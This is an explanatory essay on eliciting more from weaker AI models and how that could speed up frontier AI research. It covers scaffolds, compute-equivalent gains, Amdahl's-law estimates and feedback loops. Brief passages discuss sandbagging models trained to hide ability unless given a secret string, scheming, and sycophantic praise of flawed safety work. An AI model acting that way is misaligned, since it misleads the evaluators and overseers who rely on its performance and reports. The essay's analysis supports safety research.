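# Getting more out of weaker AI models: its effect on the pace of AI research and its benefits for safety

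## What elicitation is and what has to be decided

In AI research, elicitation means getting an existing model to perform closer to the limit of its abilities without training a new one from scratch. Developers train a large language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. Only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs. The weights usually stay fixed after training, but what the model accomplishes still depends heavily on the instructions it is given, the software around it and the computing time it may use.

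Safety researchers care about elicitation for two reasons. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack is misleading if the testers use the model badly, and a model that people use well is a better assistant for safety research. The drawback is that the same assistant is probably useful for all kinds of AI research, including the work that produces the next frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time).

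### One model, several results

Suppose someone gives a model a year of bank statements, about nine hundred lines, and asks how much went on groceries. If the model has to answer at once, it produces a plausible figure that is probably wrong, because language models are unreliable at adding hundreds of numbers in one pass. With access to a Python interpreter, the same model can write a ten-line program that does the sum exactly. The remaining errors are ones of judgement, such as whether a purchase at a supermarket's petrol station counts as food. Five separate runs will classify some of those lines differently. The user can discard every run whose categories don't add up to the total on the statements and take the most common answer among the rest. The final figure deserves far more trust than the first, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

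All this takes computation. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats a model's capability as a curve that rises with the computing budget, so if the curve is still rising when a test stops, the reported score is only a lower bound. The budget can go into one long attempt, with room to notice and fix mistakes, or into many short ones. How much a larger budget helps depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers seven benchmarks and reports that the usual budgets understate what models can do by a good deal on hard mathematics and cyber tasks, and by much less on health questions. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

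Repeated attempts help more when someone can check the answers. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all succeed is p^k. At p = 0.75 and k = 3, these are about 98% and 42%. But a user benefits from the 98% only if someone can identify the correct answer. Without a check, the user can take the majority answer, which would be right about 84% of the time, but even that gain over a single attempt disappears where the model makes the same mistake on every run.

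### The kinds of elicitation

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, sorts the methods into prompting, tool use, scaffolding, choosing among candidate solutions, and producing better data for fine-tuning in its survey *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It estimates that some of the gains are equivalent to those from 5 to 20 times more training compute. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists much the same methods and adds setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another.

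Prompting changes only the model's input text. The user can ask for a plan before an answer, show the model a few worked examples, or write the opening words of the reply for the model to continue. Tool use lets the model act through tools such as a command line or a web browser. Choosing among attempts requires a way to rank them, such as a vote, a test that code must pass, or a second model trained to score answers.

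A scaffold is the program that ties these together. It passes the task to the model, carries out the actions the model proposes, feeds back the results and decides when to stop. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, built four scaffolds around OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The simplest read commands from the model's text and could run only Bash and Python. The second used OpenAI's own format for calling tools. The third added file editing, web browsing and vision. The fourth generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one rated highest by a scoring model trained on 8,947 human ratings. More software does not guarantee a better result. Two scaffolds that METR adapted from public projects did noticeably worse than its own simplest one with the same underlying model.

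Many engineers say "harness" where others say "scaffold". Anthropic uses the words interchangeably and points out that testing an "agent" means testing the model and its harness together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs the model. The distinction matters little for judging what the whole arrangement adds, so "scaffold" can stand for both.

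Unlike other elicitation methods, light fine-tuning changes the model's weights, through a short extra round of training on a small set of examples. It still counts as elicitation on the theory that so little training cannot have taught the model much, and must have brought out abilities it already had.

### Where elicitation shades into capability and alignment

That theory is easiest to check when researchers have hidden the ability themselves. In one standard experiment on sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose, researchers train a model to answer well only when the prompt contains a secret string, and badly otherwise. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers is a strong way to recover the hidden ability. This is clearly elicitation, because the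 model's good answers when given the string show that it already had the ability.

Ordinary models have no such string. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in an AI training newsletter, compares a model to a Formula 1 car whose team keeps the same chassis and engine all season and makes it faster by improving the aerodynamics. On this view, most of what companies do after the main training run is elicitation. The rival view is that later training teaches new skills, and its supporters can point to mathematics datasets with as many as 14 million examples. The essay argues that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on a few thousand problems can do better than training on those millions of examples, which would be strange if the skill were not already latent. This inference is reasonable, but it weakens as reinforcement learning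 runs grow longer. The essay also concedes that later training can teach new skills and that it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new.

Scaffolds raise a different problem, because the ability may not be in the model at all. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write scaffolds to help a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, answer questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. The strong model saw 5% of the questions with their answers and revised its scaffold over several rounds, then took no part in the test. The best scaffold nearly doubled the weaker model's accuracy. The gains came mainly from moving the reasoning into ordinary code, sending each type of question to its own procedure, and enforcing the answer format. Longer thinking by the weaker model contributed little.

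Fixing the answer format is elicitation in the ordinary sense, because a model that knows the answer but writes it in the wrong form is underperforming. A solver in code is different, because the stronger model worked out how to do the task and wrote the method into a program. This difference hardly matters to someone worried about faster AI research, since the whole system is what speeds up research. It matters more to someone who trusts the system because the model inside it is weak.

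The border between elicitation and alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, is no sharper. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny acknowledge that alignment, elicitation and capability may have "unclear boundaries". For example, a model might review a flawed safety proposal and return three paragraphs of mild praise. It may lack the knowledge to find the flaw, or it may have the knowledge and need a better prompt. Or its training may have rewarded pleasing the reader over being right, which would be an alignment failure. These three problems look alike from the outside, and the same remedy may help with all of them. Greenblatt and Stastny distinguish elicitation from capability because, in principle, a model that really tried and had full control of its abilities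 would need no eliciting. In practice, they expect to use methods that work wherever the border lies.

Calling a project "only elicitation" therefore settles very little, because a project can fit any definition of the term and still give people a system that does things no available system did before.

### Weaker models, and why anyone works on them

A weaker model is one that is less capable than the best model its developer, or the field as a whole, has. It may be older, smaller or cheaper, or it may be an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The term is relative, and the models it covers change quickly. AISI has estimated that open models lag proprietary ones by four to eight months, so a scaffold built for a weaker model may be used with one that would have been near the frontier several months earlier.

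The most common reason to work on weaker models is money, since a safety researcher who needs ten thousand runs often cannot afford them on the most expensive model. Another reason is access, since companies use some models only internally and outsiders cannot build on those. Open weights also permit work that a company's interface does not. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and thought that full access to the weights might have produced substantially stronger results.

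The remaining reason is trust. Greenblatt and Stastny think less capable models are less likely to scheme, which means secretly pursuing aims of their own while appearing to cooperate, and are easier to oversee and control if they do. This is part of their case for eventually handing safety work to AI systems no more capable than the task requires. The capability that worries them most is general reasoning that humans cannot read. A good scaffold might make a model more useful without adding to that capability, which makes elicitation attractive for safety. But their "weaker" systems are roughly as capable as top human experts, and weak only compared with what might come later. The argument does not show that a cheap model available today is safe, or that it stays equally safe inside a scaffold that gives it memory, tools and days of working time.

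### What AI research runs on, and how safety work spills over

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that produces more capable models. Its three main inputs are researchers' labour, computing power (compute) and data. Researchers choose ideas, write code, monitor experiments and interpret the results. Experiments need compute because testing a new training method usually means training several smaller models with it before risking a large run. The data now includes problems that can be marked automatically, as well as text. A better AI assistant adds most directly to labour. It can also write or filter data. It cannot supply more chips, but it may reduce the compute wasted on badly planned experiments.

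A capability externality is an increase in general AI capabilities that results from work done for safety. Elicitation work is unusually prone to producing one, because safety testing requires good elicitation. METR's guidelines for testers (2024) call for a score that reflects what the model could do after plausible further improvement, because someone might modify it after the test. The European Union's code of practice for AI goes further by requiring signatories to test their models with elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

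A comment on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that testers who elicit badly build unwarranted confidence, while those who elicit well end up doing competitive capability work in public. Testers can partly avoid this dilemma by publishing a score without the scaffold that produced it. Still, there is strong pressure to share methods. AISI wants common elicitation practices across the safety, security "and broader capabilities communities", with spaces to exchange results responsibly. Greenblatt and Stastny say that work on making AI systems more useful in general would clearly accelerate AI progress if it succeeded.

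### Two people with a decision to make

A researcher at a small non-profit has written a scaffold to help her study deception in language models. It splits a research question into steps, runs the code for each, tries several versions and discards those that fail a check. The scaffold makes a cheap open-weight model a much better research assistant. She has to decide whether to keep improving it, and whether to release the code, share it with a few colleagues, or describe the results without it.

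A team inside an AI company is considering a proposal to spend six months doing something similar with one of the company's older models, to help its safety group. Publication matters little for this team, because the colleagues who train the next model work in the same building and would have the scaffold within a week. But the team can find out how those colleagues spend their time and what tools they already have, while the outside researcher has to guess whether the big companies overtook her work a year ago.

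Both of them need the same estimates:

1. By what route would a better-used weaker model speed up frontier development? It might do research tasks itself, or it might serve as the demonstration of a trick that a company then applies to its best model.
2. How much does the elicitation add, on work that resembles research and not only on the benchmark that its builders tuned it for?
3. How much faster does research go as a result, given that experiments still have to wait for chips?
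4. Would someone else have found the same improvement soon anyway, and is it worse to have it earlier?
5. What does safety gain, in more accurate tests and in safety research that would otherwise not get done?
6. Can anyone confine the gain to safety work, by the choice of tasks or by controlling who gets the scaffold?

The next step is to decide, and there are more options than yes or no. The outside researcher could publish her findings on deception and keep the scaffold private. The company team could fund a version that reviews safety arguments well but is no better than before at writing training code, if that turns out to be possible.

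## How better use of a weaker model could speed up frontier development

Frontier companies already have the best models, including some that nobody outside can use, so their engineers have no obvious reason to go back to last year's model. A scaffold that makes an older or cheaper model more useful might therefore seem irrelevant to how fast these companies build the next one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that companies use new systems internally before anyone else gets them. They also cite Anthropic's own figure for the share of its R&D that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

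The objection holds wherever the stronger model does the task better and the company can afford to run it. But better use of a weaker model could still speed up frontier development in five ways, each of which depends on a condition that may not hold for a particular project. A technique found on the weaker model may also work on the stronger one. The weaker model may be cheap enough for work that nobody would give the expensive one. It may write and select training data. Developers without the strongest models may use it to catch up. A striking result may bring in money for more chips.

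### A technique that carries over to stronger models

The best-known case is a five-word sentence, "Let's think step by step". In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put it after each question and let the model write out its reasoning, then gave the model the question and reasoning together and asked for the final answer. The prompts were "zero-shot", meaning they contained no worked examples. Other researchers had already used chain-of-thought prompting to get models to reason in steps, but they had to write examples for each kind of task.

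Kojima and colleagues ran their main tests on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Adding the sentence raised its accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems. On PaLM, a larger model from Google, it raised accuracy from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Newer models have long since surpassed both, so the scores are out of date, but it still matters that the same wording worked on a larger model from another company.

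The sentence did not help on every test, and it lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%. Accuracy also rose more steeply with model size when the models reasoned in steps, so someone who tried the sentence only on a very small model might have concluded that it was useless. Other techniques may help weak models more than strong ones. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, strong models wrote code that did much of GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning for it, and a model that already reasons well might gain little from such code.

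Today's reasoning models write out long chains of thought unprompted because developers have trained them to. Interconnects describes how a model that has finished its main training run learns to produce a full chain of thought when it is given maths problems and rewarded for correct answers. The model then scores higher on a wide range of reasoning tests. The essay counts this training as elicitation too, and the 2022 result fits that view well, since a single sentence brought out the behaviour without this training.

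Writing down intermediate steps plausibly helps a model for the same reason whether a prompt or a training run made it do so. In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ryan Greenblatt explained that a language model can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps before it has to output the next fragment of text. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from there, which makes it possible to solve a maths problem with fifty steps.

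The evidence that the prompt led to the reasoning models is much weaker. The prompt and the training clearly draw on the same behaviour, and prompting experiments plausibly showed developers that it was worth training. Kojima and colleagues did urge researchers to explore what models could already do before building fine-tuning datasets. But chain-of-thought prompting with worked examples came first, and training that rewards correct answers could have produced step-by-step writing by itself. To show that the prompt caused reasoning models, or made them arrive sooner, someone would need evidence of why developers began that training, which the order of events doesn't provide.

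The case is still a warning for the outside researcher with the deception scaffold, because nothing in her scaffold requires a weak model. If it also improves a company's best model, her choice of a cheap open-weight model does little to limit its effect on frontier research. She could test this by running the scaffold on a few models of different strengths. If the gain shrinks steadily as the models get better, there is less reason to worry that it will transfer to frontier models.

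### Bulk work and training data

A company that owns a stronger model may still want one that needs less compute, because chips running AI workers can't also run experiments. In 2025, Greenblatt roughly guessed that OpenAI used a quarter of its compute for serving customers, half for experiments and a quarter for large training runs. He imagined that a company with largely automated research might use a fifth of its compute to run its AI workers. OpenAI seems to be moving in that direction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months.

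A weaker model saves money only if it costs less for each acceptable result, not just for each attempt. Suppose it costs a tenth as much per attempt as a stronger model, but the scaffold needs eight attempts. The saving is then only 20%, and it disappears if an engineer has to read all eight to find the good one. Weaker models therefore work best on tasks whose results can be checked automatically and cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research of this kind, such as making models cheaper to run and improving elicitation. They expect less help with designing new model architectures, where testing an idea is expensive.

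*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better AI can speed up research. It can shrink the share of research tasks that only humans can do, or it can deliver more research for each unit of compute. Inside a frontier company, better use of a weaker model mostly does the second, because the company's best model can already do the same tasks at a higher price. A small laboratory that can't get or afford the best model may benefit in both ways.

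A weaker model could also speed up frontier development by producing training data. Greenblatt describes synthetic data, or training examples written by a model, as "a sloppy version of RL" (reinforcement learning). A model attempts many problems, and the developer either keeps the correct solutions or shows the model the right answer and has it repair its reasoning. The developer then trains the next model on the results. Elicitation matters because this only works if the data are better than what the model produces by default. With a code interpreter and twenty attempts, a weaker model may solve problems that it almost never solves on the first try, and a new model trained on those solutions may learn to solve them on the first try.

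But this needs a reliable check, or the new model will learn the old one's mistakes. Developers also need a reason not to use the stronger model, which would probably write better examples. The most likely reason is cost, especially for filtering. According to Greenblatt, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Developers who want a model to judge that much text need one that is cheap to run.

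The value of the data route is uncertain. Greenblatt thinks that training on more good text may explain much of the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but that developers can now pick out the good text and so have less left to gain. Cunningham and colleagues also treat filtering as a one-time boost, and see more room for improvement in the data and practice problems that developers use after the main training run. They cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If he is right, help with data is more valuable than it appears. It would become more valuable still if text were scarce, and Chan and colleagues report a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

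### Developers behind the frontier, and investors

The objection about stronger internal models doesn't apply to a developer that has none. The "weaker" model may be the best one available to it, and a better scaffold improves all the research that depends on that model. These developers are not far behind. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models lag by four months, which is the low end of AISI's range.

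Better methods can make up for much of a gap in resources. Greenblatt compared DeepSeek-V3, which used about 2,000 chips, with xAI's Grok 3, which used about 100,000. Grok 3 was better, but by less than the difference in chips would suggest. He attributed much of the discrepancy to DeepSeek's more efficient training, and guessed that Grok 3's real advantage was equivalent to about ten times the compute. The comparison concerns training methods, not elicitation, so it shows only that a developer with fewer chips can stay close to one with more.

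Helping a trailing developer advances the frontier only if that developer overtakes the leaders or the leaders speed up in response. Both are possible in a competitive industry, but there is little evidence about how strongly leaders react to rivals that are gaining on them. The larger concern may be that more developers get dangerous abilities sooner when the gap is smaller, which is harmful even if the frontier doesn't advance.

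The remaining route is through funding. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for chips and data, and these produce more capable AI. They add that outside investment, rather than current revenue, pays for most of the companies' spending. Spending therefore depends heavily on investors' expectations, which a public demonstration could in principle change. But one scaffold would have to stand out among many other announcements, and it is unclear whether it would raise or lower investment. Investors might conclude that existing models can do more than they had thought, or that companies need fewer expensive chips. New hardware also takes years to make and install. This is probably the slowest of the five routes and, for a single project, the one with the smallest effect. Still, it is the only route that adds chips, and the supply of chips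 may well limit the others.

### From faster labour to faster progress

When a model does research tasks, either because it is cheap or because a technique has carried over to the best model, simple arithmetic limits the effect. Suppose that a fraction f of research work goes s times faster with the model's help, and the rest goes at its old speed. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f) for the part without help and f/s for the part with help. Labour as a whole therefore speeds up by

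L = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

This is Amdahl's law, which originally described how much a program gains from running on many processors when part of it has to run in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI, treating the novel part of a task as the part that doesn't speed up. However large s becomes, L can't exceed 1/(1 − f). If AI helps with 30% of the work, even infinitely fast help makes labour only about 1.43 times faster.

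Research also needs compute, so progress does not speed up as much as labour does. A common simplification is that, with compute fixed, speeding up labour by a factor of L speeds up progress by a factor of L to the power a. Here a is the labour elasticity, the percentage by which progress rises when labour rises by 1%. If a is 1, only labour matters, and if a is 0, extra labour has no effect.

If f = 0.3 and better elicitation raises s from 1.5 to 2, the time needed for a unit of work falls from 0.7 + 0.3/1.5 = 0.9 to 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85. Labour output rises by about 5.9% (0.9/0.85 ≈ 1.059). With a = 0.4, the rate of progress rises by about 2.3% (1.059^0.4 ≈ 1.023), which adds about 8 days of progress over a year.

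These inputs are illustrative, and how much AI speeds up developers has to be measured. But the formula shows which inputs matter. The table gives the extra days of progress over a year when s rises from 1.5 to 2, for different values of f and a.

| Share of work that speeds up (f) | a = 0.2 | a = 0.4 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 20 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 37 | 67 |

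Across the table, the same improvement in the tool is worth anywhere from one day to more than two months. As AI takes on more of the research, f rises, so a sensible estimate from two years ago could be badly out of date.

The effect of elicitation also depends on whether it speeds up old tasks or makes new ones possible. Suppose AI already does its 30% of the work ten times faster. Doubling that speedup to twenty times raises labour output by only 2%, because the work it helps with already takes hardly any time. Extending the tenfold speedup from 30% of the work to 40% raises labour output by 14%. A scaffold that makes a model reliable at tasks nobody could previously trust it with therefore deserves more concern than one that makes it faster at tasks it already does.

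Finally, the starting value of s has to describe the best help that researchers already have. That may be a plain chat window for the outside researcher, but for the company team's colleagues it is the company's strongest model with a scaffold that engineers have been improving for months. If the team's older model doesn't beat that on cost or quality, s doesn't change and this route brings no gain.

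### Is labour or compute the limit?

The example assumes a = 0.4, but there are arguments for anything from 0 to about 0.7. One way to estimate a is from spending. A company that minimises its costs will spend on each input in proportion to how strongly output responds to it, so labour's share of spending should equal its elasticity, a. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this method to get 0.7 from American data, in which labour makes up about 70% of all R&D spending. But AI research uses far more computing power than most research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models, which would suggest a value nearer 0.33. The method also assumes that companies divide their money well, which is doubtful in a fast-moving industry.

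In a forum comment, Greenblatt guessed that AI companies would be roughly indifferent between staff who work 1.6 times faster and twice as much compute. If the elasticities of labour and compute add up to one, and a is the elasticity of labour, then 1.6^a = 2^(1 − a), which gives a of about 0.6. This estimate rests on an informed guess about faster staff. Hiring more people is worth less, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.

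At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress in algorithms depends only on compute for experiments, which amounts to a = 0. The paper presents this as a plausible simplification, not a finding. The assumption has some basis because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes, it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. An assistant that writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day saves little time if the experiment then runs for two weeks.

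Greenblatt thinks compute may have been the main driver of past progress in algorithms. This is consistent with his guess about faster staff, because companies have added compute faster than people, and the extra people have been harder to use well. Compute could therefore account for most past progress even if a little more labour would help a great deal now. A decision about elicitation depends on how much that extra labour would help.

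Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to try to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, scarce compute limits progress however much labour there is. They looked at how companies' mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

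The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute depended on how compute was measured. With compute measured directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could largely replace compute. With compute measured as the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, which grow more expensive as those runs grow, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, more labour is useless without more large experiments. Both estimates rest on only 27 observations and on the assumption that research compute was always a third of training compute. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would still hold, but if it changed over time, both could be wrong.

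The dispute is about large accelerations. The effect of a 6% gain in labour depends almost entirely on how much a little more labour helps at present, while the effect of a tenfold gain depends heavily on how progress responds to much larger increases. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates how far progress could speed up with compute fixed. If labour and compute replace each other about as well as labour and machines do in American manufacturing (an elasticity of about 0.7), progress could never exceed six times its current speed. At an elasticity of about 0.83, the limit would be roughly thirty times.

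The note argues that such low ceilings are implausible. Studies of factories look at small changes in the number of workers, and don't cover workers who become cleverer or think faster. Researchers with more time could also design better experiments, stop hopeless ones early, and learn more from small ones. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, adds a thought experiment. If a laboratory with fewer and slower researchers but the same compute would make much less progress, then one with more and faster researchers should make much more. This is a good argument against a value of *a* near zero, but a weaker one for very large gains, because moving from too few researchers to enough may help far more than moving from enough to a great many.

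A shortage of compute should hold back elicitation research less than other AI research, which the general debate tends to miss. To try out a new scaffold, a researcher only has to run an existing model, whereas a new architecture may require training several models from scratch. Forethought lists scaffolding among the possible ways to improve AI without large experiments. The right value of a is therefore probably higher for elicitation research. A model that is good at improving scaffolds could speed up elicitation research a good deal even if it did little for the design of the next frontier model.

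### When gains would feed on themselves

The calculation so far treats elicitation as a one-time gain, but a better research assistant helps produce a better model, which is in turn a better research assistant. If each round of improvement leads to another at least as large, progress keeps accelerating without additional people or chips. Otherwise, the initial gain grows somewhat and then levels off.

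Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate this effect using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points, and that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point. They estimate the actual increase at about 9% per point, based on Anthropic staff who reported a fourfold gain in productivity from a model roughly 16 points above the one that was current in early 2025. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about 47%, and each later round would add less.

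Both numbers are uncertain. The paper says the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true figure further below the threshold, but it also predicts that the figure will rise as models improve. Chan and colleagues emphasize what would happen after full automation, when f reaches 1 and no slow human part remains. They cite estimates that a 1% increase in research effort would then yield 1.2% to 1.9% more software progress. If those returns held and nothing else limited progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that compute might well limit it.

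If a new elicitation technique makes every model 5% more useful for research, progress speeds up but this loop gets no stronger, because each additional point of capability still raises usefulness by the same percentage. If the technique helps stronger models more than weaker ones, each point adds more than it did before, and the loop moves closer to sustaining itself. Chain-of-thought prompting was of this second type on the maths problems, because its benefit grew with model size. Running a scaffold on models of several strengths would therefore show whether it transfers and give some idea of whether it strengthens the loop.

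The pace of AI research depends on how soon an improvement adds to research capability, as well as how much it adds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies two main obstacles to a rapid feedback loop, which are fixed computing power and the months it takes to train each new generation of models. Chan and colleagues report that these training runs can take three months or more, and suggest that developers could avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training.

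Scaffolds and light fine-tuning suit short improvement cycles because they don't require repeating the slow original training. The Interconnects essay gives an example from its author's work on OLMoE, a small open model. Between two versions, the team raised the model's average score on their tests from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the original training unchanged. If each round of improvement made research 2% more productive, one round per three-month training run would give a 2% gain each quarter. One round a week would give thirteen rounds in that time, which compound to about 29%.

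However, the weekly gains would not stay at 2% for long. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until that part nears its natural limit or another part holds back the whole process. Elicitation has such a limit by definition. A team that improves its scaffold every week may use up most of an older model's hidden ability within a few months, and would then have to wait for a new model to make gains that large again.

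## Measuring how much elicitation adds to a model

The value of s in the speed-up formula depends on how much better a model performs when used well. Published estimates of this gain range from no detectable improvement to the equivalent of thousands of times more training compute. Much of that spread comes from how researchers set up their comparisons.

### A fair comparison in six steps

Suppose the outside researcher wants to find out what her scaffold adds to her cheap open-weight model. She could proceed like this:

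1. Fix the model. Every run should use the same version with the same settings. A company can update a hosted model halfway through an experiment, and she would then credit her scaffold with the company's work.
2. Set a competent baseline. She should compare the scaffold with the best ordinary way of using the model, which today means a clear prompt, standard tools and a simple loop. Otherwise she mostly measures how bad the alternative was.
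3. Match the inference budget. Inference means running a trained model, and a scaffold that makes eight attempts at each task needs far more of it than a single attempt. Unless the baseline gets the same computation, she can't tell good design from extra spending.
4. Use held-out tasks. She should build the scaffold on one set of tasks and measure it on another. This guards against a scaffold that works only because it fits the quirks, or even the answers, of the tasks she tuned it on.
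5. Repeat the runs. The same model in the same scaffold can solve a task once and fail it the next time, so a single run may show a gain that is only luck.
6. Test the same technique on a stronger model. Without this step she learns what the scaffold does for her own work, but not what it might do inside a frontier company.

The third step can greatly shrink a gain. Suppose the model solves 30% of her tasks in one attempt, while the scaffold, which makes five attempts and keeps one that passes a check, solves 60%. If five plain attempts with the same check solve 55%, her design accounts for only five of the 30 percentage points gained.

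Small test sets also make the effect of elicitation hard to measure. With 50 tasks in each condition, a baseline of 40% and a scaffolded score of 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 19 points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero. Running both versions on the same tasks usually narrows the margin, because hard tasks tend to be hard for both. Repeating the runs averages out the model's randomness, but it takes more tasks to reduce the effect of chance in which tasks were chosen.

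She will also have to decide which failures to count. METR's guidelines separate spurious failures, such as a fault in the test software, from real ones. Testers may repair spurious failures even during the final test, by patching the run or counting it as a success. They should try to fix real failures while working on the development tasks, but not during the final test. She has to apply the same repairs to the baseline as to her scaffold. If she repairs tool crashes only in the scaffold's runs, the scaffold will appear to help even if it doesn't.

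In the protocol it published in July 2025, AISI also calls for a pilot study and asks its researchers to share negative results as well as positive ones. Sharing negative results saves colleagues from repeating failed experiments. It also helps prevent overconfidence, since someone who reads only about the scaffolds that worked will overestimate how well the next one is likely to work. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

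### Gains measured in training compute

Ten points on a maths test and ten points on a coding test may be improvements of very different sizes. In its 2023 survey, with Tom Davidson as lead author, Epoch AI dealt with this by converting each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as the technique does. The calculation has four steps:

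1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did (parameters are a model's adjustable weights). Google trained both versions on the same amount of text, so training compute grew in proportion to size. The prompting therefore helped at least as much as increasing training compute by a factor of about 9 (540/62).

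Often no convenient pair of models exists, and the survey has to assume that performance rises by a fixed number of points each time compute grows by a given factor. If R times more compute adds D points and the technique adds d points, the gain is

R^(d/D).

One of the surveyed papers trained a model to score maths solutions, using human marks for each step of the reasoning rather than only for the final answer. This added 8 points, while about 200 times more compute added 20. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the method was worth 200^(8/20), or about 8, times more compute. The same assumption can also produce nonsense. It implies a gain of 1.2 million times on one set of maths problems for Minerva, a Google model that was trained on carefully cleaned scientific papers and gave the most common of its many answers to each problem. The survey calls some of these estimates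 implausible.

The table gives one example from each of the survey's five categories.

| Category | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | about 0.1% | the same |
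| Prompting | Chain of thought | about 9 on two maths tests | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores and rates many possible actions | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A trained verifier picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | A model trains on its own coding solutions after a program has checked them | over 22 on a coding test | about 0.04% | the same |

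According to Epoch AI, some techniques improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. People still quote this figure, but it describes models from 2020 to 2023. Developers have since built several of the techniques into their models, and a model that already reasons step by step can't gain that ability again.

The "less than 1%" figure covers only the one-time cost. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on the coding test, but it used about 80 times as much computation per problem as plain prompting, and GPT-4 was given no extra computation. This comparison is a reasonable way to test what someone could do with an old model and a large budget, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a company would gain anything by using the old model.

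The estimates are shaky for other reasons too. The survey includes no new experiments and takes its data for each technique from a single paper, which may have used tests chosen to favor the technique. The survey says it probably overestimated the gain from chain of thought, because Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size. Data from newer models showed smaller gains. The measure is also misleading where extra training barely helps, because even a trivial improvement then looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. And it doesn't work for a scaffold that lets a model do something no bare model can do, such as run a program and react to the result.

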